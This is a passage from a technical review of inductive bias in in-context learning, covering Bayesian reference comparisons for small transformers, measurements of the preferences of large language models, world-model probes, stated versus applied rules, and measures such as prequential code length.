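Raventós and colleagues checked whether the networks above their threshold had not trained for long enough. They trained the small network for 2 million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold did not move. For most lists below the threshold, the time at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as the square root of the number of vectors. Above 1,024 vectors, the network instead kept approaching ridge regression until training ended.

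Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this continues. In their urn experiments, the relative distance kept moving slowly towards the memorising predictor even at high task diversity. Some of the conflict may come from the measures. Suppose the squared distance between the two predictors is 0.040. With more training, a network's squared distance from the generalising predictor falls from 0.050 to 0.010, and its squared distance from the memorising predictor falls from 0.082 to 0.034. The network is now closer to the generalising predictor, but its relative distance has moved from 0.1 to 0.2, towards the memorising one. This happens when training removes errors unrelated to either predictor.

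Newer work is divided too. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measured the delay between the start of generalisation and the first sign of memorisation. The delay grew with the number of tasks, roughly as the inverse square of the distance to about 7,000, so going from 6,000 to 6,500 tasks would quadruple it. On this trend, the delay would become infinite at about 7,000 tasks. This supports a real limit, but it is an extrapolation, and the paper presents the limit as a hypothesis.

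*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) presents a theory of documents generated from a mixture of topics. In this theory, the specialised solution eventually replaces the general one even above the threshold, although the general one lasts longer as diversity increases. For now, a claim that a network has settled on the generalising predictor holds only for the training lengths tested.

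### Symbols that hide the pattern

If the network can't use the symbols to detect a template, the gap stays large as the network grows but disappears when the symbols change. This happened when Dalal and colleagues relabelled the symbols of their shift task in every sequence and gave the order in a header. A series of controls narrowed down the reason for the transformers' failure:

| Control | Average entropy error | Explanation it counts against |
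|---|---|---|
| 2.8, 25, 152 and 316 million parameters | 1.28, 1.20, 1.19 and 1.17 bits | too few parameters |
| 500,000 training steps instead of 150,000 | 1.28 bits from step 10,000 onwards | too little training |
| 8, 32 and 64 symbols | 0.63, 1.84 and 2.30 bits | a peculiarity of 16 symbols |
| one fixed relabelling for all sequences | 0.009 bits | the symbols' arbitrary names |

The sizes of the errors fit the earlier finding that the network treated shifts as arbitrary mappings. A predictor that only excludes outputs already used, and spreads its probability evenly over the rest, would have average entropy errors of 0.74, 1.27, 1.79 and 2.29 bits on 8, 16, 32 and 64 symbols, all close to the networks' errors.

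This changes how to interpret the networks' implicit posterior, which was close to 0 for shifts. A Bayesian who ignored the header would get nearly the same value without having ruled out shifts, so the value doesn't show that the networks considered the shift template and rejected it. Without the order of the symbols, even someone certain that the rule is a shift usually can't tell which unused symbol it predicts. The formula for the implicit posterior requires one template to predict a single answer, and the shift template doesn't do this for a predictor that ignores the header.

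#### Reading the header and using it

To check whether the networks could read the header at all, Dalal and colleagues trained a transformer only to translate a symbol into its number, and it reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. They trained another to translate a symbol, add a shift and translate the result back. After 150,000 steps it was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. This second task involved no choice of template, so the main difficulty lies in combining the translation with the arithmetic rather than in weighing shifts against other mappings.

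Attention patterns in the 25-million-parameter network are consistent with this. Later tokens directed 35.8% of their attention to the header, close to the 36.0% expected from uniform attention. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the earlier test in which scrambling or removing the header made no difference.

The effect of relabelling depends on the task. When multiplication modulo 17 replaced addition, the error was 0.03 bits with number tokens and 1.17 bits with relabelled ones. Relabelling did not increase the error on swaps, which need no arithmetic.

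The exact sizes of these errors are less reliable than the contrast between them. The 25-million-parameter network's error is 1.20 bits in the scaling test, 1.28 in the long run and 1.55 in the header test, and Dalal and colleagues don't explain the differences. They also report an error of 0.12 bits for number tokens, but a much lower one for the fixed relabelling in a network of the same size. These two conditions should be equivalent, because number tokens are also arbitrary labels to a network trained from scratch. The difference probably comes from variation between training runs. Both inconsistencies are far too small to explain a change from more than 1 bit to 0.009.

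### Too little capacity or training

If the model lacks capacity or training, the gap between it and the Bayesian reference shrinks when the network gets more layers or more data. Feder and Urbanke found this on a source with a hidden encoding, in which 16 labels stand for pairs of values.

One value in each pair comes from a set of 2 and the other from a set of 8, and each follows its own Markov chain. A predictor that has the mapping from labels to pairs needs to estimate only 58 free probabilities, 2 for the small chain and 56 for the large one. If it treats the labels as one ordinary chain, it needs to estimate 240. A predictor can estimate only 58 if it can infer, within each sequence, which labels share a value.

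| Predictor | Regret after 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|
| two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 bits |
| Bayesian that ignores the pairs | 0.124 bits |
| eight-layer transformers with more training, two runs | 0.0402 and 0.0397 bits |
| Bayesian reference | 0.0378 bits |

The eight-layer networks had both more layers and more training, so the table alone can't show which made the difference. In the earlier comparisons, four times as much training hardly improved the two-layer network, but twice as much training more than halved the eight-layer network's small remaining gap. This suggests that two layers were too few for this source, and that the eight-layer network's remaining gap came at least partly from too little training.

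Feder and Urbanke also varied only the depth, using pairs of 8 by 8 values with a fixed encoding. The two-layer and four-layer networks trained on the same number of sequences. The largest gap fell from 0.124 bits with two layers to 0.044 and 0.049 bits in two runs with four layers.

The labels changed meaning in every sequence in this experiment too, yet the eight-layer networks came within about 0.002 bits of the reference. Changing the labels' meaning is therefore not enough by itself to explain the failure on shifts. Here the networks could get the information they needed from which labels tend to follow which in the sequence, and they never had to do arithmetic on numbers from a header.

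#### When neither size nor new symbols help

Some failures don't show either sign clearly. On functions $ax + b$ modulo 17, the larger network of Dalal and colleagues did no better than the smaller one. Averaged over eight runs, the entropy error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million parameters and 1.12 bits with 25 million. Changing labels can't be the cause, because the number tokens had stable meanings. Dalal and colleagues suggest that the network needs modular division to find $a$, and that this calculation is too deep for it to learn.

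But they didn't try longer training here, or the schedule that starts with more sequences from the smaller template. Since the network learned to recognise shifts only after a long plateau, its failure on $ax + b$ could still be due to how it was trained, even though extra parameters made no difference.

### The order of checks

The first thing to check is the numerical error of the reference, since every other comparison depends on it. If the gap to Bayes on test sequences from the training mixture is negative by more than the sampling error, the reference or the test set probably contains a mistake. The numerical error must also be well below the gap under study. An error of 0.01 bits wouldn't affect the conclusion about the relabelled shifts, but it would be five times the 0.002-bit gap between the eight-layer networks and their reference.

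The experimenter should check the choice of prior next, because this requires only another calculation. For a network trained on a fixed list, the experimenter should compute both the memorising and the generalising predictor. If the network matches neither, or matches a different one depending on the length of the list, the experimenter should then check its stage of training, which takes little work if the checkpoints already exist. This check should come before any change to the network, because two architectures can reach the same stage at different times and so appear to have different preferences.

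The experimenter should test the representation before the capacity, because the test takes fewer resources and the effect can be much larger. In the shift experiment, using 112 times as many parameters reduced the error by 0.11 bits, while a fixed relabelling removed nearly all of the error. To test the representation, the experimenter should keep the templates and the network the same and give every symbol one stable meaning. If the error remains, training the network on each part of the task separately may show which part it can't learn.

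Training a small and a large network, each on a short and a long schedule, tells us more about whether capacity is the cause than a single large run does. If only the longer schedule reduces the disagreement, the network needed more training, whereas if only the larger network reduces it, the network needed more capacity. If neither does, a preference built into the architecture becomes a serious possibility, but the network may still be unable to learn one of the calculations. Control prompts can distinguish these two explanations if the templates aren't nested.

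## Measuring the preferences of large language models

The training mixture of a large language model is unknown, so any Bayesian reference depends on a prior the experimenter chose. Sensible priors can differ a lot, even for a prompt as short as the five-bit one.

Suppose the prompt contains all 16 inputs on which "copy the first bit" agrees with the majority of bits two, four and five. Three analysts each give half of the prior to copying and half to majority votes, but they define the two templates differently:

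| Copying template | Majority template | Average probability of the first bit's answer on disputed queries |
|---|---|---|
| the first bit | bits two, four and five | 0.50 |
| any one bit | any three bits | 0.58 |
| the first bit | any three bits | 0.82 |

The examples rule out four of the five ways to copy a bit and six of the ten majority votes, so the posterior depends on how many functions each template originally contained. A model that gave the first bit's answer a probability of 0.82 would match one of these references exactly but look strongly biased compared with another.

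Label words such as *positive* and *negative* also have meanings for a language model, which has seen them in many reviews, whereas labels have no prior meaning for a small transformer trained on renamed symbols. Adding an instruction at the top of the prompt or asking the model to reason in writing first can change its answer even if the examples stay the same. A measured preference therefore applies to one model and one wording of the prompt.

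An experimenter who doesn't know the training mixture can still say that a model prefers one named function to another on a certain kind of prompt. The experimenter can also compare the model with a family of priors and report which comes closest, though the closest one need not be the model's actual prior.

### Preferences between named candidates

In January 2023, Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 on ambiguous prompts in ordinary English. One version, davinci, had only learned to continue text, while text-davinci-002 had extra training to follow instructions. In one prompt, every example with the label 1 was a positive film review and every example with the label 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on sentiment or on subject. The model's label for a positive restaurant review shows which feature it uses. For each pair of features, they used three random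 sets of examples and 1,200 queries.

Both versions of GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002, mostly labelled reviews by sentiment rather than by features such as length, subject or final punctuation mark. On tasks with two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to use superficial features, such as whether the sentences shared the same words, while text-davinci-002 used the meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's extra training may have included similar tasks. Neither version had a clear preference on toxic comments. Each comparison used only three sets of examples, so small differences are unreliable, but the contrast between the two versions is enough to show that GPT-3's preference depended on the version.

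Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the less usual feature, such as subject instead of sentiment. The table gives the share of disputed queries on which the models' answers followed that feature, averaged over all the tasks:

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| label words that describe the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
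| an instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| an explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| eight of the 16 examples contradict the usual feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

If the two features were the only candidates and the labels contained no errors, one contradicting example would rule out the usual feature. With eight contradicting examples, text-davinci-002 still followed the usual feature on 48% of the queries. Explanations affected this model more than contradicting examples did.

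The averages hide large differences between features. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the alternative feature was whether the second sentence contained a negation. Contradicting examples raised text-davinci-002's score only from 34.7% to 35.4%, while an instruction raised it to 63.4%. The model could therefore detect negation to some extent but didn't infer from the examples that negation mattered. When the feature was shared words, no change to the prompt raised the score above 52%, but this may be because the model couldn't use the feature, not because it preferred another. When the feature was whether a text was a government document or fiction, suitable label words alone raised the score from 28.7% to 95.5%.

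Deora and colleagues published their test of GPT-4 in June 2025, using inputs of five, six or seven bits. Each prompt had its own random choice of three voting bits. They recorded only the most probable token for each of 50 prompts. GPT-4 mostly copied the first bit when the examples were ambiguous. It agreed more with the majority on the control prompts, but "flip the first bit" also fitted those prompts.

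The result fits several priors, although Deora and colleagues interpret it as Occam's razor. In the five-bit example, a Bayesian whose hypotheses are copying the first bit and taking the majority of any three bits gives the first bit's answer a probability of at least 0.71 on every disputed query. If this Bayesian printed only the most probable answer, the score for copying would still be 100%.

### Testing against an assumed prior

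Despite these problems, a numerical comparison can be useful if the assumed prior is explicit. Dalal and colleagues gave five language models the same task as one of their small transformers. The models had to choose between two templates, one containing the mappings that swap 16 numbers in pairs and the other containing all one-to-one mappings of those numbers. The reference gave the two templates equal prior probability.

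Each prompt stated that a function *f* maps the integers from 0 to 15 one-to-one, listed pairs such as f(3) = 9 and f(7) = 2, and asked for an output such as f(9), which would be 3 if *f* swaps pairs of numbers. The prompts did not mention swaps. Each model received 100 sequences except Claude, which received 50 because of cost.

| Model | What the experimenters could observe | Entropy error | Posterior error |
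|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | five most probable tokens | 0.60 bits | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | five most probable tokens | 0.83 bits | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 sampled answers | 0.95 bits | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | five most probable tokens | 1.07 bits | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 sampled answers | 0.55 bits | 0.50 |
| small transformer trained on the task | all probabilities | 0.011 bits | 0.004 |

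The language models' behavior was qualitatively Bayesian. Their uncertainty fell as the prompt included more pairs, and their implicit posteriors moved in the right direction. But their calibration was much worse than the small transformer's. Dalal and colleagues report that GPT-4o's entropy error was about 55 times as large.

They call this figure directional rather than exact, partly because they saw only part of each model's output distribution. For the OpenAI models, they spread the unobserved probability evenly over the remaining numbers. For the others, they estimated the distribution from 20 answers, which can cause a large error by itself. If a model gave 14 outputs equal probability, the entropy estimated from 20 answers would be about 0.55 bits too low on average. The comparison also favours the small transformer over the language models, because only it had trained on exactly this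 mixture.

The two error measures rank the models differently, so comparing only entropies can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest entropy error and the largest posterior error. It was therefore about as uncertain as the reference but weighted the templates differently.

The posterior error also depends on the prior, so it can be large even when the updating is flawless. Someone told only that a function is one-to-one has little reason to expect pairwise swaps half the time. Suppose a perfect Bayesian gives swaps a prior of 1% and sees five pairs, of which the third reverses the first and the fifth reverses the second. This Bayesian's posterior for swaps is 0.15 after the third pair and 0.71 after the fifth, compared with 0.95 and 0.996 for the reference.

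An experimenter could check for this by fitting the prior share of swaps to the model's posteriors after some numbers of pairs, then using that share to predict its posteriors after other numbers. If a single share worked throughout, the model would weigh evidence as the reference does and differ only in its prior. Without such a check, we can't treat the factor of 55 as a measure of how badly language models reason about templates. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

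### Finding the closest prior in a family

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several priors instead of one. The priors were Gaussian processes, in which a formula called the *kernel* uses the distance between two inputs to determine how strongly the function's values at those inputs are related. A Matérn ½ kernel produces jagged curves, and a squared exponential kernel produces very smooth ones. The *length scale* sets how far apart two inputs can be before the function's values there become nearly unrelated.

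The functions shown to the models came from these two kernels with length scales of 1 and 8. There were 200 functions for each combination of kernel, length scale and number of input variables, which ranged from one to four. Each function was evaluated with a little noise at 50 random inputs between 0 and 29. The prompt contained 0 to 49 of the resulting input-output pairs, and the model had to print the output for a new input. The main tests used the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model family.

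#### How accurately the models predicted

Akata and colleagues judged accuracy against two baselines. The first, Gaussian process regression with the kernel that generated the function, was intended as a lower limit on the error. The second, a rule that repeats the output of the nearest example, was intended as an upper limit on the error of a model that only looks up earlier answers.

The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression and well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The two larger models did better than the smallest and did not differ significantly from each other. Errors were about the same with one input variable as with four.

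The nearest-neighbour rule is very easy to beat here. Akata and colleagues state a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. With these values, always answering 0 gives an average absolute error of 0.036. The nearest-neighbour rule can't do better than that, because the noise in the copied example adds to the noise in the new output. Even a predictor that knew the function perfectly would have an error of 0.025. The fall in error as examples accumulated is better evidence of learning, although part of the fall may come from learning the typical size of the outputs.

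With short length scales, the models had a lower error than Gaussian process regression after a few examples. No predictor can have a lower average error here than the exact Bayesian predictor, so either the difference is due to chance or the regression was not exactly that predictor.

#### Which kernel fitted best

To infer the models' preferences, Akata and colleagues calculated the probability of each printed answer under Gaussian processes with different kernels, given the same examples. They averaged the log-likelihoods and took the kernel with the highest average as an approximation of the model's bias. For functions of one variable, the Matérn ½ kernel, which favours jagged functions, had the highest average whether the examples came from jagged or smooth functions. The squared exponential kernel, which favours smooth functions, fitted worst. They found the same pattern in Gemma and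 Llama models.

This would mean that language models prefer rougher functions than people do, but the method has a serious flaw, which Akata and colleagues acknowledge. A kernel can score higher only because its predictive distribution is wider. Suppose a smooth and a rough kernel both predict 0.50 for a query, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20. If the model answers 0.65, the probability density of that answer is 0.09 under the smooth kernel and 1.51 under the rough one, which is 17 times higher even though both kernels made the same prediction.

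They tested for this by running Gaussian processes with known kernels through the same analysis. When a process with the smooth kernel predicted smooth functions, its answers were much more likely under the rough kernel. The method therefore picks the wrong kernel for a predictor with a known prior, so we can't rely on it when it picks the rough kernel for a language model. After a correction for the width of the distributions, smooth kernels fitted better in some cases. The models' answers still fitted short length scales best, which is some evidence that the models expect functions to vary over short distances.

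With two input variables, the best kernel was a somewhat smoother Matérn kernel, and with three or four it was the squared exponential. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models favour smoother functions in higher dimensions. The width of the distributions may also explain this. Examples lie farther apart when there are more input variables, and at long distances the squared exponential kernel's correlations fade faster than the Matérn ½ kernel's, so the squared exponential can give wider predictions.

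A safer measurement would be the squared distance between the model's answer and each kernel's mean prediction, as in the experiments on small transformers, because a kernel then gains no advantage from being uncertain.

#### Attempts to change the preference

Akata and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model further on smooth functions of one variable, updating only small matrices added to each layer. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the correct outputs, with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for being close to those outputs.

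Both methods reduced the error on new functions towards that of Gaussian process regression. They also made the answers more likely under most kernels, especially the smooth ones. But supervised fine-tuning tended to make answers about jagged functions less likely, while reinforcement learning improved the fit on jagged and smooth functions by similar amounts. Akata and colleagues take this as some evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better.

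Greater accuracy could also produce the larger gains under smooth kernels that they interpret as a shift in the model's preference. In the example above, suppose training moves the model's answer from 0.65 to 0.60. Both kernels still predict 0.50, but the log density rises by 2.5 under the smooth kernel and by only 0.16 under the rough one. The experiment clearly shows that further training improved the predictions, but it is weaker evidence that the model's preference shifted toward smoother functions.

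### Probing for a world model

Comparing priors requires a probability for every candidate function. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoid this by testing only what a model's predictions depend on. A *world model*, as they use the term, maps each input to a state, such as a sequence of moves in a board game to the resulting board. A model that has learned the game should treat two sequences alike if they lead to the same board. Their *inductive bias probe* tests this as follows:

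1. Propose a world model, which says which inputs share a state.
2. Generate many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the state. For a board game, give each board a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Fit a fresh copy of the trained model to each dataset.
4. Ask every fitted copy for predictions on the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with the same state receive the same prediction across the copies, and whether inputs with different states receive different ones often enough.

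Many functions of the board fit each dataset of a hundred labels, so the probe doesn't score individual predictions as right or wrong. Suppose two openings lead to the same board, and four fitted copies label one of them 1, 0, 1, 1 and the other 1, 0, 0, 1. The third copy gave the same board two different labels, so it can't be using only the board, whatever the correct label is. Both scores in the last step are necessary because a model that always answered 1 would get a perfect score for treating equal boards alike.

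If the outputs are continuous, the probe instead compares distances between the model's predictions with distances between the predictions of an *oracle*, a simple predictor that receives the true state and fits the same small datasets. If the model extrapolates from the state, its predictions for two inputs should be close together whenever the oracle's are.

#### Planets without Newton

Vafa and colleagues mainly applied the probe to a transformer with 109 million parameters, which they trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends on a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They used the probe to test whether the transformer would use that state for a new task.

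Vafa and colleagues created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of the Newtonian state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. The copies' predictions were only weakly related to that state. They gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for those in very similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, but the search found a different and physically meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems,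 one of them proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the oracle's predictions.

Missing information about mass is unlikely to explain the whole failure. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so even a perfect physicist could not infer that mass from the positions. But Vafa and colleagues also ran a version with two bodies whose masses came from the same range. In an easier variant, every trajectory in the test had two labelled points in the fine-tuning data, which would let the transformer learn constants such as mass. Its predictions still didn't follow the Newtonian state.

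#### What the models used instead

Results for the board game Othello suggest that a model may learn something other than the proposed state. A transformer trained on Othello games chose a legal move about 90% of the time. This transformer and one without that training were fitted to the same small datasets and scored on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. The untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84.

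The trained transformer was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. This makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next move, because distinguishing such boards does little to improve its predictions.

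#### Updating weights or prompting

In the orbital and Othello experiments, fitting a model to a dataset meant updating its weights. The results therefore depend on the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of training steps, as well as on what the network had learned in pretraining. They don't show how a model would extrapolate if the same hundred examples were in its prompt.

The definition of the probe also covers that case. An experimenter could place each small dataset in a separate prompt, ask the model about the same new inputs and calculate the same scores without changing any weights. This would suit large language models well because it requires neither access to their weights nor a guess about their training mixture. But the experimenter must propose a world model, and a low score is evidence against only that world model.

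### The stated rule and the applied rule

Researchers can also ask a language model which rule it is following. The stated rule can differ from the one that fits the model's predictions, although asking seems to avoid the need for candidates or priors.

Dalal and colleagues found a related difference between reasoning first and answering immediately on their task with swaps. When asked to think step by step before giving an output, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were correct 9.0%, 6.0% and 7.5% of the time, close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, its most probable token was correct 21.4% of the time, and where the evidence for a swap was strong, it gave the right answer a probability of 98.7%. GPT-4o's written reasoning included the fact that outputs can't repeat but not the swaps, and it ended with a guess among the unused numbers.

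Written reasoning therefore changed the answer, so an experimenter who used only one of the two formats would have reached a conclusion about GPT-4o's preference that depended on the format. Dalal and colleagues used one wording of the prompt and a small sample, and they call the result suggestive.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested stated rules more systematically. Its inputs had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and the label depended on only a few of them. One rule might require the second attribute to be high and the fifth to be low or medium. Other rules required at least one condition to hold, or at least a certain number of them. The study used 48 rules, and each prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled examples.

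These examples fit only one of the rules under consideration, so ambiguity could not explain why a model stated the wrong rule. The four models were versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral Small with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

The models labelled 67% to 83% of new inputs correctly when they answered directly, depending on the model and the type of rule. The rules they stated gave the correct label for only 50% to 63% of new inputs, where guessing would give 50%. No model identified exactly the relevant attributes. On average, the models listed nearly all the attributes as relevant (6.6 to 7.5).

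Liu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of answer on the same queries:

| Model | Only the direct answer was correct | Only the stated rule was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 33 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 86 | 34 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 90 | 22 |

There are only two labels, so the model's direct answer contradicted its stated rule on every query counted in the table. That happened on 102 queries for Qwen2.5 and 120 for Gemma 2. The stated rule gave the opposite label for between 32% and 39% of the correct direct answers. The models labelled inputs much more accurately when Liu and colleagues gave them the true rule, so general difficulty with explicit rules doesn't explain these contradictions.

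These results don't show which rule produced the direct answers, or whether any rule did. If a model answered based on similarity to the examples, it would have no rule to report, but it might state a plausible one anyway.

#### Hints and training

Liu and colleagues next gave the models parts of the true rule. The relevant attributes alone were often enough for the models to state the right rule when all conditions had to hold, but not for the other types of rule. When the hint also included the required levels of those attributes, the models stated the right rule in 81% to 100% of cases for rules that required all conditions or at least one to hold. But for these rules, this fuller hint contains the whole answer, because the prompt already states how the conditions combine.

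When Liu and colleagues added one wrong level to each condition in the hint, the rate of correct rules fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, often to below 20%. They call this fragile recovery. We would also expect it if the models had mostly copied the hint instead of checking it against the examples.

Step-by-step reasoning and repeated self-correction did not reliably improve the stated rules, but training did. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on rules that require a certain number of conditions:

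| Training | Correct rule stated | Direct answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 64% |
| on stating rules | 96% | 50% |
| on stating rules and answering directly | 97% | 98% |

After training only on stating rules, the model nearly always stated the right one but answered new queries no better than chance. A model can therefore do either task without being able to do the other. Training on both tasks improved performance on both, including on types of rule absent from the training data, but this doesn't prove that the model uses its stated rule when it answers.

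When a prompt fits several functions, an experimenter can ask the model to state the rule in a separate copy of the prompt, have a program apply that rule to the queries where the candidate functions give different answers, and count how often the program's outputs match the model's direct answers. If they often differ, the direct answers are the evidence for the model's preference, and the stated rule is a separate result.

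## Judging whether the preference helps on unseen examples

A preference for one function helps only if that function is right often enough. Suppose templates $A$ and $B$ give different answers to a query, and a model gives $A$'s answer a probability of 0.9375, or 15/16. It then loses 0.09 bits when $A$ is right and 4 bits when $B$ is right. If $A$ is right on a share $r$ of such prompts, the expected log loss is

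$$L(r) = r\log_2\tfrac{16}{15} + (1-r)\log_2 16 .$$

This gives a loss of 0.34 bits if $A$ is right 15 times in 16, and 2.05 bits if it is right half the time. A predictor that splits its probability evenly loses 1 bit in both cases. The model beats the even split only if $A$ is right on more than 77% of the prompts.

The best possible predictor gives $A$'s answer exactly the probability $r$. If the model gives it $q$ instead, its extra loss is

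$$D(r \,\|\, q) = r\log_2\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\log_2\frac{1-r}{1-q} .$$

This is the same KL divergence as in the gap to Bayes, but with the frequencies in the test prompts replacing the training mixture's predictions. For $q = 0.9375$, it is zero at $r = 15/16$ and 1.05 bits at $r = 1/2$. Too much confidence increases the loss more here than too little, since an even split adds only 0.66 bits to the minimum loss when $A$ is right 15 times in 16.

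The share $r$ is taken over prompts that look like this one, so it depends on how common each template is in the test. In the shift experiment with equal priors, the reference gives the shift's answer a probability of 0.942 after two consistent pairs. If only 1% of the test sequences followed shifts, that answer would be right on 19% of such prompts. The average log loss of the same predictions would then be 2.6 bits higher than necessary, even though the network and the prompt were unchanged.

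### If every function were equally likely

*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites Wolpert's 1996 *No Free Lunch* theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm performs well on every task. The five-bit prompts show why. Even if the examples cover all 16 inputs on which copying and the majority vote agree, 65,536 functions still fit them. For any new query, half of these functions give 1 and half give 0, because each function can be paired with the one that differs from it only on that query.

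Averaged over all 65,536 functions, every method therefore gets half of the disputed queries right, whether it copies the first bit, takes a majority or answers at random. The average log loss is at least 1 bit per query, and a model achieves that minimum only by giving each answer a probability of 0.5. A model that gave either answer a probability of 0.9375 would average 2.05 bits.

The argument depends on every function being equally likely, which isn't true of most data sources. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) instead assumes that a learner is given related tasks from one environment. Baxter proves that, under certain restrictions on the available sets of functions, a set that works well on enough training tasks will also work well on new tasks from that environment. The guarantee doesn't extend to other environments. We therefore have to specify the distribution of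 functions a transformer will be given before we can call its preference good.

### Error on held-out queries

The simplest measure of quality is the error on queries that don't appear in the prompt, either the share of wrong answers or the average squared difference. It ignores the model's confidence, so a model that gives $A$'s answer a probability of 0.51 has the same error rate as one that gives it 0.9375, although their log losses can differ widely.

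The result also depends on which queries the test includes. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, compared ordinary transformers with a version that had to compress the examples into a short vector before using the query. This prevented it from comparing the query directly with the examples and so encouraged it to infer the function's parameters.

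All the models predicted accurately on queries like those in training. When the queries for the regression tasks came from a distribution three times as wide, every model's error rose substantially, and the compressed version did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Yet the compressed version had often recovered the right parameters, and giving it the correct formula for computing outputs from them greatly improved its predictions on distant queries.

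A network can identify the right function and still calculate its values wrongly. Testing ordinary and distant queries separately helps distinguish this failure from a harmful preference. If the answers are wrong on ordinary queries, the network may have chosen the wrong function. If they are wrong only on distant queries, it may have learned to calculate the function only near its training inputs.

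### Log loss over the whole prompt

Held-out error usually describes one prompt length. To include how quickly a model learns, an experimenter can add up its log loss on each output as the prompt grows:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \log_2\frac{1}{q(y_{i+1} \mid x_{i+1}, D_i)},$$

where $D_i$ contains the first $i$ pairs. This is the *prequential code length*, the number of bits needed to encode the outputs if we use the model's predictions and let it learn from each output before predicting the next. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, describe it as the area under the curve of loss against the number of examples. A method that needs 50 examples to find the right function accumulates a large loss along the way, even if its final answer is perfect.

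For the shift task, the code lengths of three Bayesian predictors after three pairs are:

| Predictor | Sequence follows a shift | Sequence contradicts every shift |
|---|---|---|
| considers only shifts | 4.00 bits | infinite |
| considers all one-to-one mappings equally likely | 11.71 bits | 11.71 bits |
| gives each template half its prior | 4.99 bits | 12.71 bits |

The mixed predictor saves almost 7 bits if the sequence follows a shift and loses 1 bit if it doesn't, even after all 16 pairs. If a template has prior share $\pi$, including other templates adds at most $\log_2(1/\pi)$ bits to the code length, however long the prompt is. A template with a prior share of zero has no such limit. Including a broad template is therefore a safeguard that adds few bits.

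A trained transformer can come close to this limited extra loss. In one of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, each sequence came from one of three equally common families of sources, so not knowing the family could add at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of loss. Over the first four predictions, the Bayesian predictor's extra loss was 0.176 bits. Two training runs of a two-layer transformer had extra losses of 0.209 and 0.212 bits, which also included the networks' other errors.

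#### Why training on this loss favours simple functions

The total next-token loss used to train a transformer is a prequential code length, averaged over training sequences. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that training therefore favours functions that are simple as well as accurate, because simple functions can usually be learned from fewer examples. To test this, they trained a second set of transformers to predict outputs already in the prompt, which rewards fitting the examples but not predicting new ones. Both sets had to compress the prompt into a short vector, which stopped the second set from looking up the answers.

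The transformers trained on new outputs predicted unseen examples better on short prompts, but the difference disappeared on long ones. After 15 noisy examples of a linear or cubic function, the other transformers added unnecessary higher powers to fit the noise. The comparison is good evidence that the training objective can produce a useful preference for simplicity, particularly when examples are scarce.

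A low code length doesn't guarantee the lowest error at every prompt length. Elmoznino and colleagues also used a version of the game Mastermind, in which each example pairs a guess at a hidden eight-digit code with the number of correct digits. With few examples, their transformer predicted better than a small neural network trained from scratch on each set of examples, but with many examples it predicted worse. For someone who always has plenty of examples, the error at the end of the curve is more useful than the area under it.

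They also tested GPT-4 on Mastermind in 2024. GPT-4 had a higher cumulative loss than a baseline that ignored the guesses and predicted each answer in proportion to its frequency in the prompt. The result comes from an old model and one unusual task, but it shows that broad pretraining doesn't ensure a short code length on every new task.

### Information needed to generalise

Boopathy and colleagues measure how much guidance a learner needs, beyond the training examples, to find a function that works on new data. They start with a distribution over candidate functions $f$ and define the required *inductive bias* as

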